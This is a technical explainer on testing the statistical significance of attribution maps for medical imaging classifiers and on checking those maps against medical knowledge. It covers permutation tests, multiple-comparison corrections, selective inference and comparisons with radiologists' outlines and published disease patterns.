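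## Testing attribution maps for statistical significance

Suppose a paper reports that the hippocampus is "significant" in an Alzheimer's attribution map, with a p-value of 0.01. The meaning of that p-value depends on the null hypothesis, and researchers test attribution maps against several different ones.

| Null hypothesis | How to find out what chance gives | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
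| The labels carry no information about the images | Shuffle the diagnoses and retrain the model | Training on the real diagnoses gives this region a higher score than training on meaningless ones |
| Patients and healthy people have the same attributions | Shuffle the finished maps between the groups | This model's maps differ between the groups |
| The model's output does not depend on this region, given the rest of the image | Replace the region with realistic content that fits the rest | The model relies on the region |
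| The diagnosis does not depend on this variable, given the others | Replace the variable in the same way and measure the prediction error | The variable adds information about the diagnosis |

With enough patients, the suppressor variable from Example A, $X_2$, would be significant in three of these four tests. The exception is the comparison of the two groups' attributions, because with Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero, the attribution of $X_2$ is a fixed multiple of its value, which has the same distribution in sick and healthy people.

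### Shuffling the labels and retraining

A permutation test of a group map against meaningless labels goes as follows.

1. Fix the preprocessing, the training procedure, the attribution method and the way of scoring a region.
2. Train the model on the real diagnoses, compute the group map and record the region's score $T$.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, but leave each scan intact.
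4. Train a new model from scratch on the shuffled diagnoses and compute the map in exactly the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $M$ times, which gives the scores $T_1,\dots,T_M$.
6. Compute the p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{m: T_m\ge T\}}{M+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/1001, or about 0.001, however high the region's real score is. *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging* (Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues, 2021) uses the same correction with 1,000 shuffles, but tests whether an Alzheimer's classifier's error is lower than chance. A classifier can pass that test even if its attribution map is wrong.

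*Bayesian multi-task learning for decoding multi-subject neuroimaging data* points out that leaving each scan intact preserves the correlation between neighbouring voxels. Step 4 has to include every choice that depended on the labels, such as selecting features. If the real map is an average over ten training seeds, each shuffled map needs ten seeds too. If the diagnosis is more common at one hospital, the team should shuffle the diagnoses within each hospital. Otherwise a network that only recognizes the hospital can get a small p-value.

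The overall size of the scores can also mislead. A network trained on meaningless labels may give nearly the same output for every test patient, so all its attributions are small. Compared with these, every region in the real map may look significant, even those the real network hardly uses. Dividing each map by its total score reduces this problem.

*Support vector machine-based classification of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls* applies the test to individual voxels. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine, which gives each voxel a weight, and retrained it on 5,000 sets of shuffled labels. They then compared each voxel's real weight with its weights from the shuffled runs. The null hypothesis was that the labels have no association with the training data as a whole. A voxel with a small p-value could therefore be a suppressor, so the p-value doesn't show that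 the voxel itself differs between patients and healthy people.

The main obstacle is computing time. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, studied linear classifiers that distinguish 50 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia from 50 healthy people by the thickness of their cortex. They used 10,000 shuffles with 1,000 rounds of cross-validation each, so every p-value required ten million trained classifiers. That is feasible for linear classifiers, but Siegel and colleagues' networks took about two days each to train, so 1,000 shuffles would occupy one graphics processor for five and a half years. A team that has time for only 19 shuffles can reach a p-value of 0.05 only if none of the shuffled scores is as high as the real one.

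Some researchers use the shuffles to estimate the shape of the null distribution instead of counting. In *Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis*, they shuffled the labels 2,000 times and calculated the mean $\hat\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_v$ of each voxel's shuffled weights. They then measured how far the real weight $w_v$ lies from that mean:

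$$t_v=\frac{w_v-\hat\mu_v}{\hat\sigma_v}$$

A value of 4 gives a p-value of about 0.00006, whereas counting 2,000 shuffles can't give less than 0.0005. The smaller p-value is accurate only if the weights follow a normal distribution even in the extreme tails, where there are few shuffles to check this. The researchers report that fewer than 0.01% of the voxels failed a test of normality at the 5% level. But about 5% should fail by chance even if every distribution is normal, so their test was probably too lenient to be reassuring. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler et al., 2016) discusses other ways to save time, including approximating only the tail.

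A team can try any such procedure on data with no real effect before relying on it. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues split healthy people at random into two groups and tested whether their classifier could tell the groups apart. The rate of false positives was close to the chosen threshold, as it should be.

### A shortcut for linear classifiers

For linear SVMs, Gaonkar and Davatzikos (2013), in *Analytic estimation of statistical significance maps*, replaced the shuffles with a formula that is more than a thousand times as fast. When there are far more voxels than participants, each weight is approximately a sum over the participants:

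$$w_j\approx\sum_i B_{ji}\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, and $B_{ji}$ depends only on the scans. Shuffling changes the signs $y_i$ but leaves every $B_{ji}$ alone. A shuffled weight is thus a sum of fixed numbers with random signs. If the groups are equally large, its mean is zero and its variance is $\sum_i B_{ji}^2$, which gives

$$z_j=\frac{w_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i B_{ji}^2}}$$

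The formula doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose attributions are not a fixed linear function of the labels.

Gómez-Verdejo, Parrado-Hernández and Tohka (2019), in *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging*, compared the shortcut with a method of their own. They simulated scans of 100 patients and 100 healthy people in which six brain regions differed. At a threshold of 0.05, the shortcut flagged 0.8% of the irrelevant voxels but found only 7.6% of the relevant ones. Separate t-tests of each voxel found 26% of the relevant voxels and flagged about 5% of the irrelevant ones. On real scans of people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy people, the number of voxels the shortcut selected varied widely between samples, with a mean of about 1,900 and a standard deviation of about 2,300.

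Gómez-Verdejo and colleagues did not compare the formula with actual shuffling, so these results don't show that it is a poor approximation. The problem may be the weights. When many neighbouring voxels carry the same information, an SVM spreads the weight among them, so no single weight stands out. *Regionally discriminative multivariate statistical mapping* introduces a later method, MIDAS, which trains classifiers on local parts of the image and also replaces the shuffles with a formula.

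### Testing many regions at once

If a map contains only noise and a team tests 100 independent regions at a threshold of 0.05, about five will be significant by chance. The probability of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.0005. No region could pass with 1,000 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001. Testing the 29,852 voxels in Gómez-Verdejo and colleagues' scans would require about 600,000 shuffles. The correction is also stricter than necessary when neighbouring regions have similar scores.

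The maximum statistic avoids both problems. For each shuffle, the team records only the highest score anywhere in the map, then compares every real score with these maxima. If the highest score exceeds 3.5 in 5% of the shuffles, and the real scores are 4.1 for the hippocampus and 3.2 for the amygdala, only the hippocampus is significant at the 5% level. This controls the family-wise error, the chance of any false finding in the whole map. It also accounts for correlation between regions, since two regions that always have the same score raise the maximum no more than one does. The scores need a common scale, or the noisiest region will determine most of the maxima. *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns* applies this method to connections in the brain, using the highest average accuracy from each of 500 shuffles.

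A team can correct for its own choices in the same way. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten feature sets of different sizes, repeated the whole selection for each of 10,000 shuffles, and kept the highest of the ten chance accuracies each time. Someone who has tried 60 versions of a Grad-CAM map could likewise record the best result among the 60 for each shuffle.

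Cluster tests suit effects that extend over neighbouring voxels. Researchers set a threshold, join adjacent voxels above it into clusters and record the largest cluster in each shuffled map. *Multivariate and repeated measures (MRM)*, which presents software for such tests, describes two measures of a cluster, its size (the number of voxels) and its mass (which also takes their values into account). The p-value applies to the whole cluster, so if a significant cluster covers the hippocampus and adjacent tissue, the test doesn't show that the hippocampus itself has an effect.

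The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings. To keep it below a level $q$, the usual procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ regions. For example, if five regions have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, and $q$ is 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts three regions. Bonferroni would accept two, and testing without correction would accept four.

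Controlling the false discovery rate is a sensible choice for screening, when a later study will test each candidate. Controlling the family-wise error is safer for naming one region as a biomarker, because a 5% false discovery rate allows about two false regions in a list of 40 without showing which they are. Filtering the list afterwards also weakens the guarantee. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* used a $q$ of 0.01 and then kept only clusters of at least 50 significant voxels. Requiring large clusters may remove noise, but the 1% rate applies to the full list and may not hold for the clusters that remain.

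### Pixels and resampled models are not patients

A test can also give a tiny p-value because it counts the same information many times. Statisticians call this false replication, or pseudoreplication. Suppose a team has maps from 20 patients and treats the 1,000 hippocampal voxels in each map as separate observations, so that it seems to have 20,000. If the scores of any two voxels in one patient have a correlation of $\rho=0.3$, the true variance of the average is larger than the calculated one by a factor of

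$$1+(1000-1)\times 0.3\approx 301$$

The standard error is then about 17 times too small, so an unremarkable difference of half a standard error would appear as almost nine standard errors. Averaging each patient's voxels into one number before testing avoids this problem.

Resampled models cause the same problem. Gómez-Verdejo and colleagues trained 10,000 SVMs, each on a random half of the participants, and counted how often each voxel's weight was positive. An irrelevant voxel should have a positive weight about half the time. If a voxel's weight is positive in 60% of the SVMs, a test that treats them as independent gives

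$$z=\frac{0.6-0.5}{\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/10{,}000}}\approx 20$$

But all 10,000 models draw on the same 200 people, so the researchers use a variance correction. For half-samples, it almost entirely removes the division by 10,000, and $z$ falls to 0.2. To be significant, a weight must have the same sign in about 94% of the models. The correction is only approximate, since the basic version of their method still flagged 11% of the irrelevant voxels in the simulation instead of 5%.

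Cross-validation rounds share participants too, and Golland and Fischl warn that the variation between rounds understates the uncertainty of an accuracy estimate. Likewise, training a model with five seeds on 100 patients still gives a sample size of 100, not 500. *MVPA-Light*, a paper on software for analysing brain recordings, explains that repeated recordings can serve as the sample for a conclusion about one person, but each person counts only once in a conclusion about a group.

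### Comparing the maps of two groups

Another permutation test needs less computation because it leaves the network unchanged. Researchers compute a map for every test participant, shuffle the maps between patients and healthy people many times, and check whether the real difference between the groups is unusually large compared with the shuffled differences. The participants should be people the network did not train on. Otherwise it may have memorized their diagnoses, which could make the maps differ even if the disease left no trace in the scans.

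When a classifier was trained to detect a disease, the maps of patients and controls can be expected to differ significantly somewhere. If patients get higher outputs on average, their Integrated Gradients scores must add up to a higher total, so the test is useful only for showing where the difference lies. A significant difference is more informative for a network trained for another purpose, such as the age network that Siegel and colleagues applied to people with multiple sclerosis. Even in that study, significance did not show which of the contradictory results for the ventricles was right.

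Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, start from the group difference itself. Their test uses a network to turn each image into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and then measures the distance between the averages of the two groups, with $n$ and $m$ images:

$$S=\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\big\|\bar\phi_X-\bar\phi_Y\big\|^2$$

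Shuffling the group labels gives a p-value for $S$ without retraining, because the numbers for each image don't change. To explain the result, the researchers trace the gradient of $S$ back to the last convolutional layer and build a map as in Grad-CAM. The map shows which parts of an image affect the difference between the groups, rather than one patient's diagnosis.

The researchers tried this on slices of brain MRI, and the maps highlighted the hippocampus and the tissue around it. This is weak evidence for the method, because they had defined the two groups by the size of the hippocampus. Each group contained 918 slices, and if several came from one person, the shuffles would have to keep them together.

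The p-value applies to $S$, not to the map or to any region it highlights, so even a noisy map could accompany a very small p-value. One could test the regions by recomputing the maps for each shuffle and recording the maximum, which should be computationally feasible because the network stays fixed.

Javanbakhat and colleagues also score each participant by how much removing that participant lowers $S$. In photographs of the retina, the scores tended to rise with the severity of diabetic eye disease, which is a useful plausibility check. They also report that the p-value rises as they remove the highest-scoring participants. This is weaker support, because the score already measures how much each participant adds to $S$.

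### Regions chosen by the map

Researchers often choose the brightest region of an attribution map and then use the same data to test it for statistical significance. This makes false positives more likely, since the network may have highlighted the region only because noise made it look unusual. Selective inference corrects for this reuse of the data.

Suppose a map highlights a region only if it is brighter than healthy tissue by at least 1.9 standard errors, and the observed difference is 2.1. An ordinary one-sided test gives $P(Z\ge 2.1)=0.018$. But the team would never have tested a region with a difference below 1.9. Among noise regions that pass this limit, the probability of reaching 2.1 is

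$$\frac{P(Z\ge 2.1)}{P(Z\ge 1.9)}=\frac{0.018}{0.029}\approx 0.62$$

With a neural network, the limits are much harder to find. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, solve this for class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. They compare the average brightness of the highlighted region with the same region in a reference image from a healthy person. The calculation then varies this difference, $Z$, while holding everything else in the two images constant, and finds the set $\mathcal Z$ of all values for which the network would highlight exactly the same region. The corrected p-value is

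$$p_{\text{selective}}=P\big(|Z|\ge|Z_{\text{obs}}|\;\big|\;Z\in\mathcal Z\big)$$

The calculation can be exact because many convolutional networks consist of piecewise linear steps. As the difference varies along the line of possible values, the highlighted region can change only at certain points, which the software can compute.

On a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. On a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. In simulations with pure noise, the corrected test produced false positives at the intended 5% rate, while the ordinary test produced far too many. A Bonferroni correction also controlled the false positive rate, but it detected the fewest real effects because it had to account for all $2^n$ regions the network might have chosen in an image with $n$ pixels.

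The guarantee depends on Miwa and colleagues' assumption that the noise is normally distributed, has a known variance and is independent from pixel to pixel. In MRI scans, noise is often correlated between neighbouring voxels, especially after smoothing. The reference image is another difficulty, because no two healthy brains are identical. When there is little noise, the test could detect an ordinary difference in anatomy and give a small p-value for a healthy person.

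Even if the assumptions hold, the test compares two images and doesn't measure how much the model relies on the highlighted area. If a network that detects collapsed lungs highlights a chest tube, that area will differ significantly from the same area of an X-ray without a tube. A small p-value would confirm that the highlighted area is unusual, but not that it shows the disease or that the network used it.

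A team with many patients can choose regions from the attribution maps of half the patients and test them in the other half. This is simpler than selective inference and avoids its assumptions about noise. Selective inference is most useful when the data can't be split, as with a single patient's scan.

### Testing one variable when features are correlated

For clinical variables or regional brain measurements, a common test shuffles one variable among the test patients and measures how much the prediction error rises. This can be misleading when variables are correlated. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the thickness of two neighbouring brain regions, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. A memory score equals $x_1$ plus noise, so $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. With limited training data, however, a model might learn

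$$f(x)=0.7\,x_1+0.3\,x_2$$

Apart from the unavoidable noise, the model's mean squared error is $0.3^2\times(2-2\times0.9)=0.018$. Shuffling $x_2$ removes its correlation with $x_1$ and raises the error to $0.3^2\times 2=0.18$. The difference, 0.162, is the apparent importance of $x_2$. Adding test patients only makes this estimate more precise and more statistically significant. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) derives this problem for linear models in general.

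Their remedy is to replace the variable with a realistic draw given the others.

1. Train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict $x_2$ from the other variables.
2. Subtract this prediction from each patient's real value.
3. Shuffle the remainders among the patients and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the new values and record how much the error rises.
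5. Repeat the shuffle, and divide the average rise by its standard deviation to get a z-score and a p-value.

In the example, the new $x_2$ is $0.9\,x_1$ plus another patient's remainder. It has the same correlation with $x_1$ as before, so the error stays at 0.018 and the importance is zero.

In Chamma and colleagues' simulations with 300 people and 100 variables, plain shuffling produced more false positives as the correlations rose, while the conditional method kept false positives at the chosen rate. The two methods ranked the variables about equally well, so the conditional method's advantage is its more reliable p-values. The researchers also predicted age and other characteristics of 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers. For age, 16 of the 66 brain measurements identified as important with plain shuffling were not identified as important with the conditional method. This result fits the theory,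 although nobody knows which of the 16 were false findings.

Plain shuffling still suits a claim that the model relies on a feature, since the model in the example does put weight on $x_2$. The conditional test shows whether $x_2$ is worth measuring when $x_1$ is already available, but not whether $x_2$ is associated with the outcome. A suppressor passes the test without such an association. Conversely, if the left and right hippocampus carry almost the same information, each will have an importance near zero, even though both shrink in Alzheimer's disease. Testing them as a group solves this problem.

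*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) applies conditional testing to a single patient's prediction. In its example, a patient's Shapley values are 0.30 for age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height. Reporting only weight would leave out other possible reasons, but reporting every feature with a value above zero would tell the doctor little. The values alone don't provide a cutoff for deciding which features to report.

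Their test starts from a set $C$ of features whose values are known, such as blood pressure and weight. It draws the unknown features many times from people with similar known values and records the model's outputs. It then does the same with the patient's age known as well. With $\tilde X_C$ for a record that keeps the patient's values for the features in $C$ and draws the rest, the null hypothesis for feature $j$ is that the two sets of outputs have the same distribution:

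$$f(\tilde X_{C\cup\{j\}})\overset{d}{=}f(\tilde X_C)$$

Teneggi and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, each difference that SHAP averages sets an upper and a lower bound on the expected p-value of the corresponding test. A Shapley value is therefore related to significance but is not itself a p-value. Drawing realistic feature values is hard in practice because it requires knowing how the features occur together. The number of sets of other features to test also grows, from 8 per feature with four features to more than 500,000 with twenty, so it makes sense to test only one or two sets that match a clinical question.

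### Limiting false discoveries in deep networks

Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, gives a procedure that limits the false discovery rate for a broad class of deep networks. The null hypothesis for a feature is that the outcome does not depend on it, given all the others. The researcher splits the participants into two halves and trains a separate network on each. For each network, the importance of feature $j$ is the sum of its gradients over the participants, $\xi_{j1}$ or $\xi_{j2}$. The two values combine into one statistic, for example

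$$M_j=\operatorname{sign}(\xi_{j1}\,\xi_{j2})\,\min\big(|\xi_{j1}|,|\xi_{j2}|\big)$$

A relevant feature should have the same sign in both networks and therefore a large positive $M_j$. For an irrelevant feature, the signs agree half the time, so $M_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $M_j$ below $-u$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie above $u$. If 40 features lie above $u$ and 3 lie below $-u$, the estimated false discovery rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. The procedure uses the lowest $u$ that keeps this estimate within the chosen limit.

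Sawaya simulated 500 features with a limit of 10%. The table gives the results for a standard fully connected network and normally distributed data.

| Participants | False discovery rate | Share of relevant features found |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 19% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 3% |

The method makes few errors but needs a lot of data, partly because each network uses only half of it. About half of the simulated features were relevant, a far larger share than one would expect in, say, a study of 500 genes and a rare disease.

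The assumptions exclude much medical data. The first layer must connect every input to every neuron, whereas a convolutional network for scans starts with small local filters. The proof also limits how features can be correlated and rules out discrete variables such as sex. Gradients with opposite signs cancel in the sum, so if both very low and very high potassium are dangerous, potassium's total may be near zero and its effect may go undetected. For now, the procedure is better suited to research on large tables of measurements than to validating a scan model.

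### Significant but tiny

With enough participants, even a trivial difference in attribution becomes significant. For two groups of $n$ people whose average attributions differ by $d$ standard deviations,

$$z\approx d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

Suppose a region's mean score differs by only 0.03 standard deviations between patients and healthy people. With 50 people per group, $z$ is 0.15 and the p-value is about 0.88. With 20,000 per group, which a study like UK Biobank could supply, $z$ is 3 and the p-value is about 0.003. But a randomly chosen patient would have a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person only 51% of the time. A large difference of 0.8 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.07 with ten people per group, so a region that isn't significant in a small study may still matter.

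Golland and Fischl found the same pattern in classification accuracy. Their classifier was right about 70% of the time whether they tested it on 10, 20 or 40 people per round, but the p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007. Only the last result would pass a threshold of 0.01.

A paper should therefore report the size of an effect with a confidence interval, in units readers can judge. For a group map, this could be the share of patients in whom the region ranks among the top ten, or the overlap between patients and healthy people. For a claim that the model relies on a region, it could be the change in predicted risk when realistic content replaces that region. The team should decide before the analysis how large a change would matter. If it sets the minimum at 2 percentage points and the estimate is 0.1, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15, the region has a real but negligible effect on the model's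 output.

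## Comparing the explanation with medical knowledge

Once a team has found a pattern that is unlikely to be noise, it can ask whether the pattern makes medical sense. Many researchers start with this question. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new methods for explainable AI (XAI). Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, the most common of the twelve criteria.

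A team can compare an explanation map with medical knowledge in four ways, from weakest to strongest: ask doctors what they think of the map, measure its overlap with outlines drawn by doctors, compare it with published disease patterns, or test whether it predicts an independent measurement or a later outcome. All four need a control for ordinary anatomy. Scans of the same type show the same organs in roughly the same places, so a map that marks the same spot in everyone can agree well with medical knowledge and still contain no information about the model or the patient.

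### Expert opinion of the map

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) trained networks to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and used 16 attribution methods to explain the networks' predictions. Each patient had four kinds of MRI image, called sequences. Six neurosurgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely the areas the methods highlighted matched their clinical judgment.

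The neurosurgeons agreed poorly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was only 0.16. An extended version of the evaluation gives 0.53, still below the usual minimum of 0.667. One neurosurgeon's comments suggest a reason. The map showed the tumour's location very well on one sequence, but the neurosurgeon gave it 75 out of 100 because doctors look mainly at a different sequence. If the network did rely on the first sequence, the neurosurgeon marked down a correct explanation.

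The doctors' ratings also agreed poorly with a deletion test, which measures how much faster accuracy falls when deletion follows the explanation than when it is random. LIME had the best test score, 0.37, but the doctors rated it 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Occlusion scored 0.13 on the test and was rated 0.6. With only six doctors, the ratings are rough, but they don't support using a doctor's approval as a measure of faithfulness.

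It is better to have several doctors rate the maps separately, before they learn the model's diagnosis. Decoys mixed in with the real maps serve as a control. These can be maps from a network with random weights, or another patient's map fitted to this patient's scan. If the decoys get nearly the same ratings as the real maps, the doctors are responding to the anatomy in the scan rather than to the maps.

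It also helps to ask about medical accuracy separately, because an explanation can contain false information even when the diagnosis is right, and a reader may still find it convincing. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-ray explanations, three radiologists rated how clinically correct the information in each explanation was on a seven-point scale.

### Overlap with expert outlines

Experts can outline the disease on each image before seeing any map, instead of giving an opinion. A common measure of agreement between the map and the outline is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses IoU as part of its plausibility score. Another measure is the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring point lies inside the outline.

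Saporta, Gui and colleagues used both measures to compare Grad-CAM with radiologists. In the first version of their study, from 2021, they combined 30 networks trained on a large public set of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on 668 other X-rays. To show how closely people agree, three more radiologists outlined the same findings and marked a representative point for each. By each measure, Grad-CAM did worse than these three radiologists on nine of the ten findings. The table gives some of the hit rates.

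| Finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 90% | 97% |
| Enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs) | 76% | 95% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 62% | 51% |
| Pneumothorax | 40% | 100% |
| Lung lesion | 22% | 86% |

Only 11 X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so that row is uncertain. The difference for consolidation was not statistically significant. The IoU was lower throughout. For an enlarged heart, it was 0.28 for Grad-CAM and 0.71 for the radiologists. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM reached only 0.03. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the radiologists scored only 0.12, so we can learn little about the map from Grad-CAM's 0.15.

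The published version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), tested seven attribution methods and found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on small findings and complex shapes. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the overall result as unfavourable to the maps. Later work has not found a general remedy. In the 2026 test of eleven methods on X-ray models that answer in text, none was consistently faithful. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* found that most automatic scores cannot replace the radiologists.

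The 90% for an enlarged heart looks impressive, but the heart is large and always in nearly the same place. A fixed dot in the middle of the average heart might do about as well. Arun and colleagues' average mask is one control for this. Another is to compare each patient's map $M_i$ with the outlines $G_j$ of other patients who have the same finding. With $O$ for the overlap, the part that is specific to the patient is

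$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_i\,O(M_i,G_i)-\operatorname{mean}_{i\ne j}\,O(M_i,G_j)$$

If the maps have an average overlap of 0.28 with the patients' own outlines and 0.25 with other people's, most of the agreement comes from shared anatomy.

*Evaluating Explainability* recommends comparing an explanation with several levels of reference, from exact lesion outlines to indirect clues in the surrounding image. For a pneumothorax, a team could score the explanation map separately against the pocket of air, the whole lung and the chest tube. The separate scores would show if the map lies entirely on the tube, which a single low score would not.

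### Agreement with published disease patterns

Alzheimer's disease has no visible border on a scan, so nobody can outline it. Researchers can instead average the explanation maps of many patients and compare the result with brain changes reported in earlier studies.

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, did this with 502 ADNI scans, from 250 people with Alzheimer's and 252 healthy people. Their best network classified 87% of the scans correctly. The reference map came from a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of 77 earlier studies with 3,817 participants, which had reported 773 affected locations in the brain. The researchers smoothed the average attribution map, kept the voxels above a threshold, and calculated the Dice overlap between the remaining area $A$ and the reference area $B$:

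$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

This is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas with nothing in common.

| Map | Best overlap | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Weights of a linear SVM | 0.479 | 12 mm |

The researchers conclude that all three methods capture the disease pattern fairly well and better than the linear model does. The overlaps are hard to interpret, though, for two reasons. First, each overlap is the best result from 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold, and the researchers used the reference map itself to choose the combination. They defend the search by saying that nobody knows how much smoothing the meta-analysis contains, but it makes the agreement look better than it would with settings fixed in advance. Second, they removed the white matter and the ventricles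 from the scans before training, so the maps could highlight little except grey matter, where the reference map lies.

A later conference abstract, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), adds that the linear SVM's activation pattern had an overlap of only 0.363. This is a problem for ranking methods by plausibility, because activation patterns are the only method in the comparison designed to leave out suppressors. The overlap may be low because Alzheimer's shrinks much of the brain, so the area that varies with the model's output may be larger than the locations that stand out in a meta-analysis.

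Wang and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, in which they brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 artificial scans made from those of 250 healthy people. Integrated Gradients again had the highest overlap, 0.80, compared with 0.77 for LRP, 0.76 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.74 for the SVM weights. This test supports Integrated Gradients more strongly than the comparison with the literature does, because only the hippocampus differed between the two groups.

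To control for anatomy, a team can compute the same overlap for a network with random weights and for one trained to predict something else from the same scans, such as sex. Each control needs the same search over smoothing and thresholds. Leonardsen and colleagues' randomized network showed that comparing the overlap with zero would be far too lenient. The team can also compare the map with published patterns for normal ageing and other dementias. If it matches those equally well, the agreement isn't specific to Alzheimer's.

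### Predicting a measurement or an outcome

A published pattern is the same for every patient. Matching the differences between patients is harder for a map, because a fixed anatomical template can't do it.

*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) trained two groups of networks to estimate age from the brain scans of 1,855 people aged 18 to 82. It then correlated the relevance scores in each person's maps with measured features of that person's brain. The highest correlation, 0.69, was with ventricle volume. Relevance was also strongly related to the thickness of the temporal and parietal cortex, cerebellar volume and the condition of major white matter tracts. The exception was perivascular spaces, the fluid-filled gaps around small blood vessels. These increase with age, but the networks did not use them consistently.

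The white matter result is valuable because it came from diffusion imaging, a type of scan that the networks had not received. Ventricular volume is a less independent measurement, since it is visible in the networks' own input. Age also complicates every correlation of this kind. Older people have larger ventricles, and if the relevance scores add up to the predicted age, older people get higher scores too. The two can then rise together even if the network never looks at the ventricles. A partial correlation removes this shared influence. With $R$ for relevance, $V$ for ventricular volume and $A$ for age, it is

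$$r_{RV\cdot A}=\frac{r_{RV}-r_{RA}\,r_{VA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RA}^2)(1-r_{VA}^2)}}$$

If age had a correlation of 0.85 with relevance and 0.70 with ventricular volume (both made-up figures), the correlation of 0.69 between relevance and ventricular volume would shrink to 0.25 among people of the same age. The smaller correlation is the better measure of whether the map reflects an individual's ventricles.

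Explanations can also be tested against later outcomes, which are even further removed from the training data. Leonardsen and colleagues applied their dementia classifier to people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom later developed dementia. The LRP maps helped to predict who would, adding information beyond the classifier's own prediction. Predicting the course of a disease is a much more demanding test of a map than checking whether it highlights the expected lobe.

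But the information may come from the scan rather than the explanation. The classifier's prediction is a single number, while an LRP map retains traces of the patient's whole anatomy. To test this, researchers can repeat the forecast with maps from a randomized network, and with the same number of ordinary regional volumes. If the volumes forecast dementia equally well, doctors don't need the maps to forecast it. Even a successful forecast doesn't show which voxels the classifier relied on.

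Claims about biological mechanisms need measurements from outside the image. In *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, Wu and Chen (2026) review AI models that use scans to predict how patients will respond to cancer immunotherapy. They would make mechanistic claims only about image features that researchers have linked to tissue or molecular measurements in independent data. Scarring, swelling, blood vessels and immune cells can all change the appearance of a tumour's edge, so a bright edge on a map doesn't show that immune cells are there. Even a proven link with the number of CD8 T cells, which attack tumours, doesn't show whether those cells still work or are exhausted.

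Such links can also weaken when researchers adjust for other variables. Wu and Chen describe a study of 88 people whose melanoma had spread to the brain. The MRI feature most associated with survival was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, although the trend remained similar.

### The argument from plausibility

People often conclude from a plausible map that the model has learned the right biology. For an Alzheimer's network, the full argument has four premises.

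1. The map highlights the hippocampus.
2. It does so because the network uses the hippocampus.
3. Alzheimer's disease changes the hippocampus.
4. The network uses that change, and not something else that is visible in the same place.

If all four premises are true, the network uses an effect of the disease. However, comparing the map with medical knowledge only shows that the disease is known to affect the highlighted area. It provides no direct evidence for the second and fourth premises.

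A confounded model can break the fourth, for example if it uses the hippocampus to recognize age instead of Alzheimer's. Neurosurgeons would still approve of the map, it would still overlap with the meta-analysis, and relevance might well correlate with hippocampal volume.

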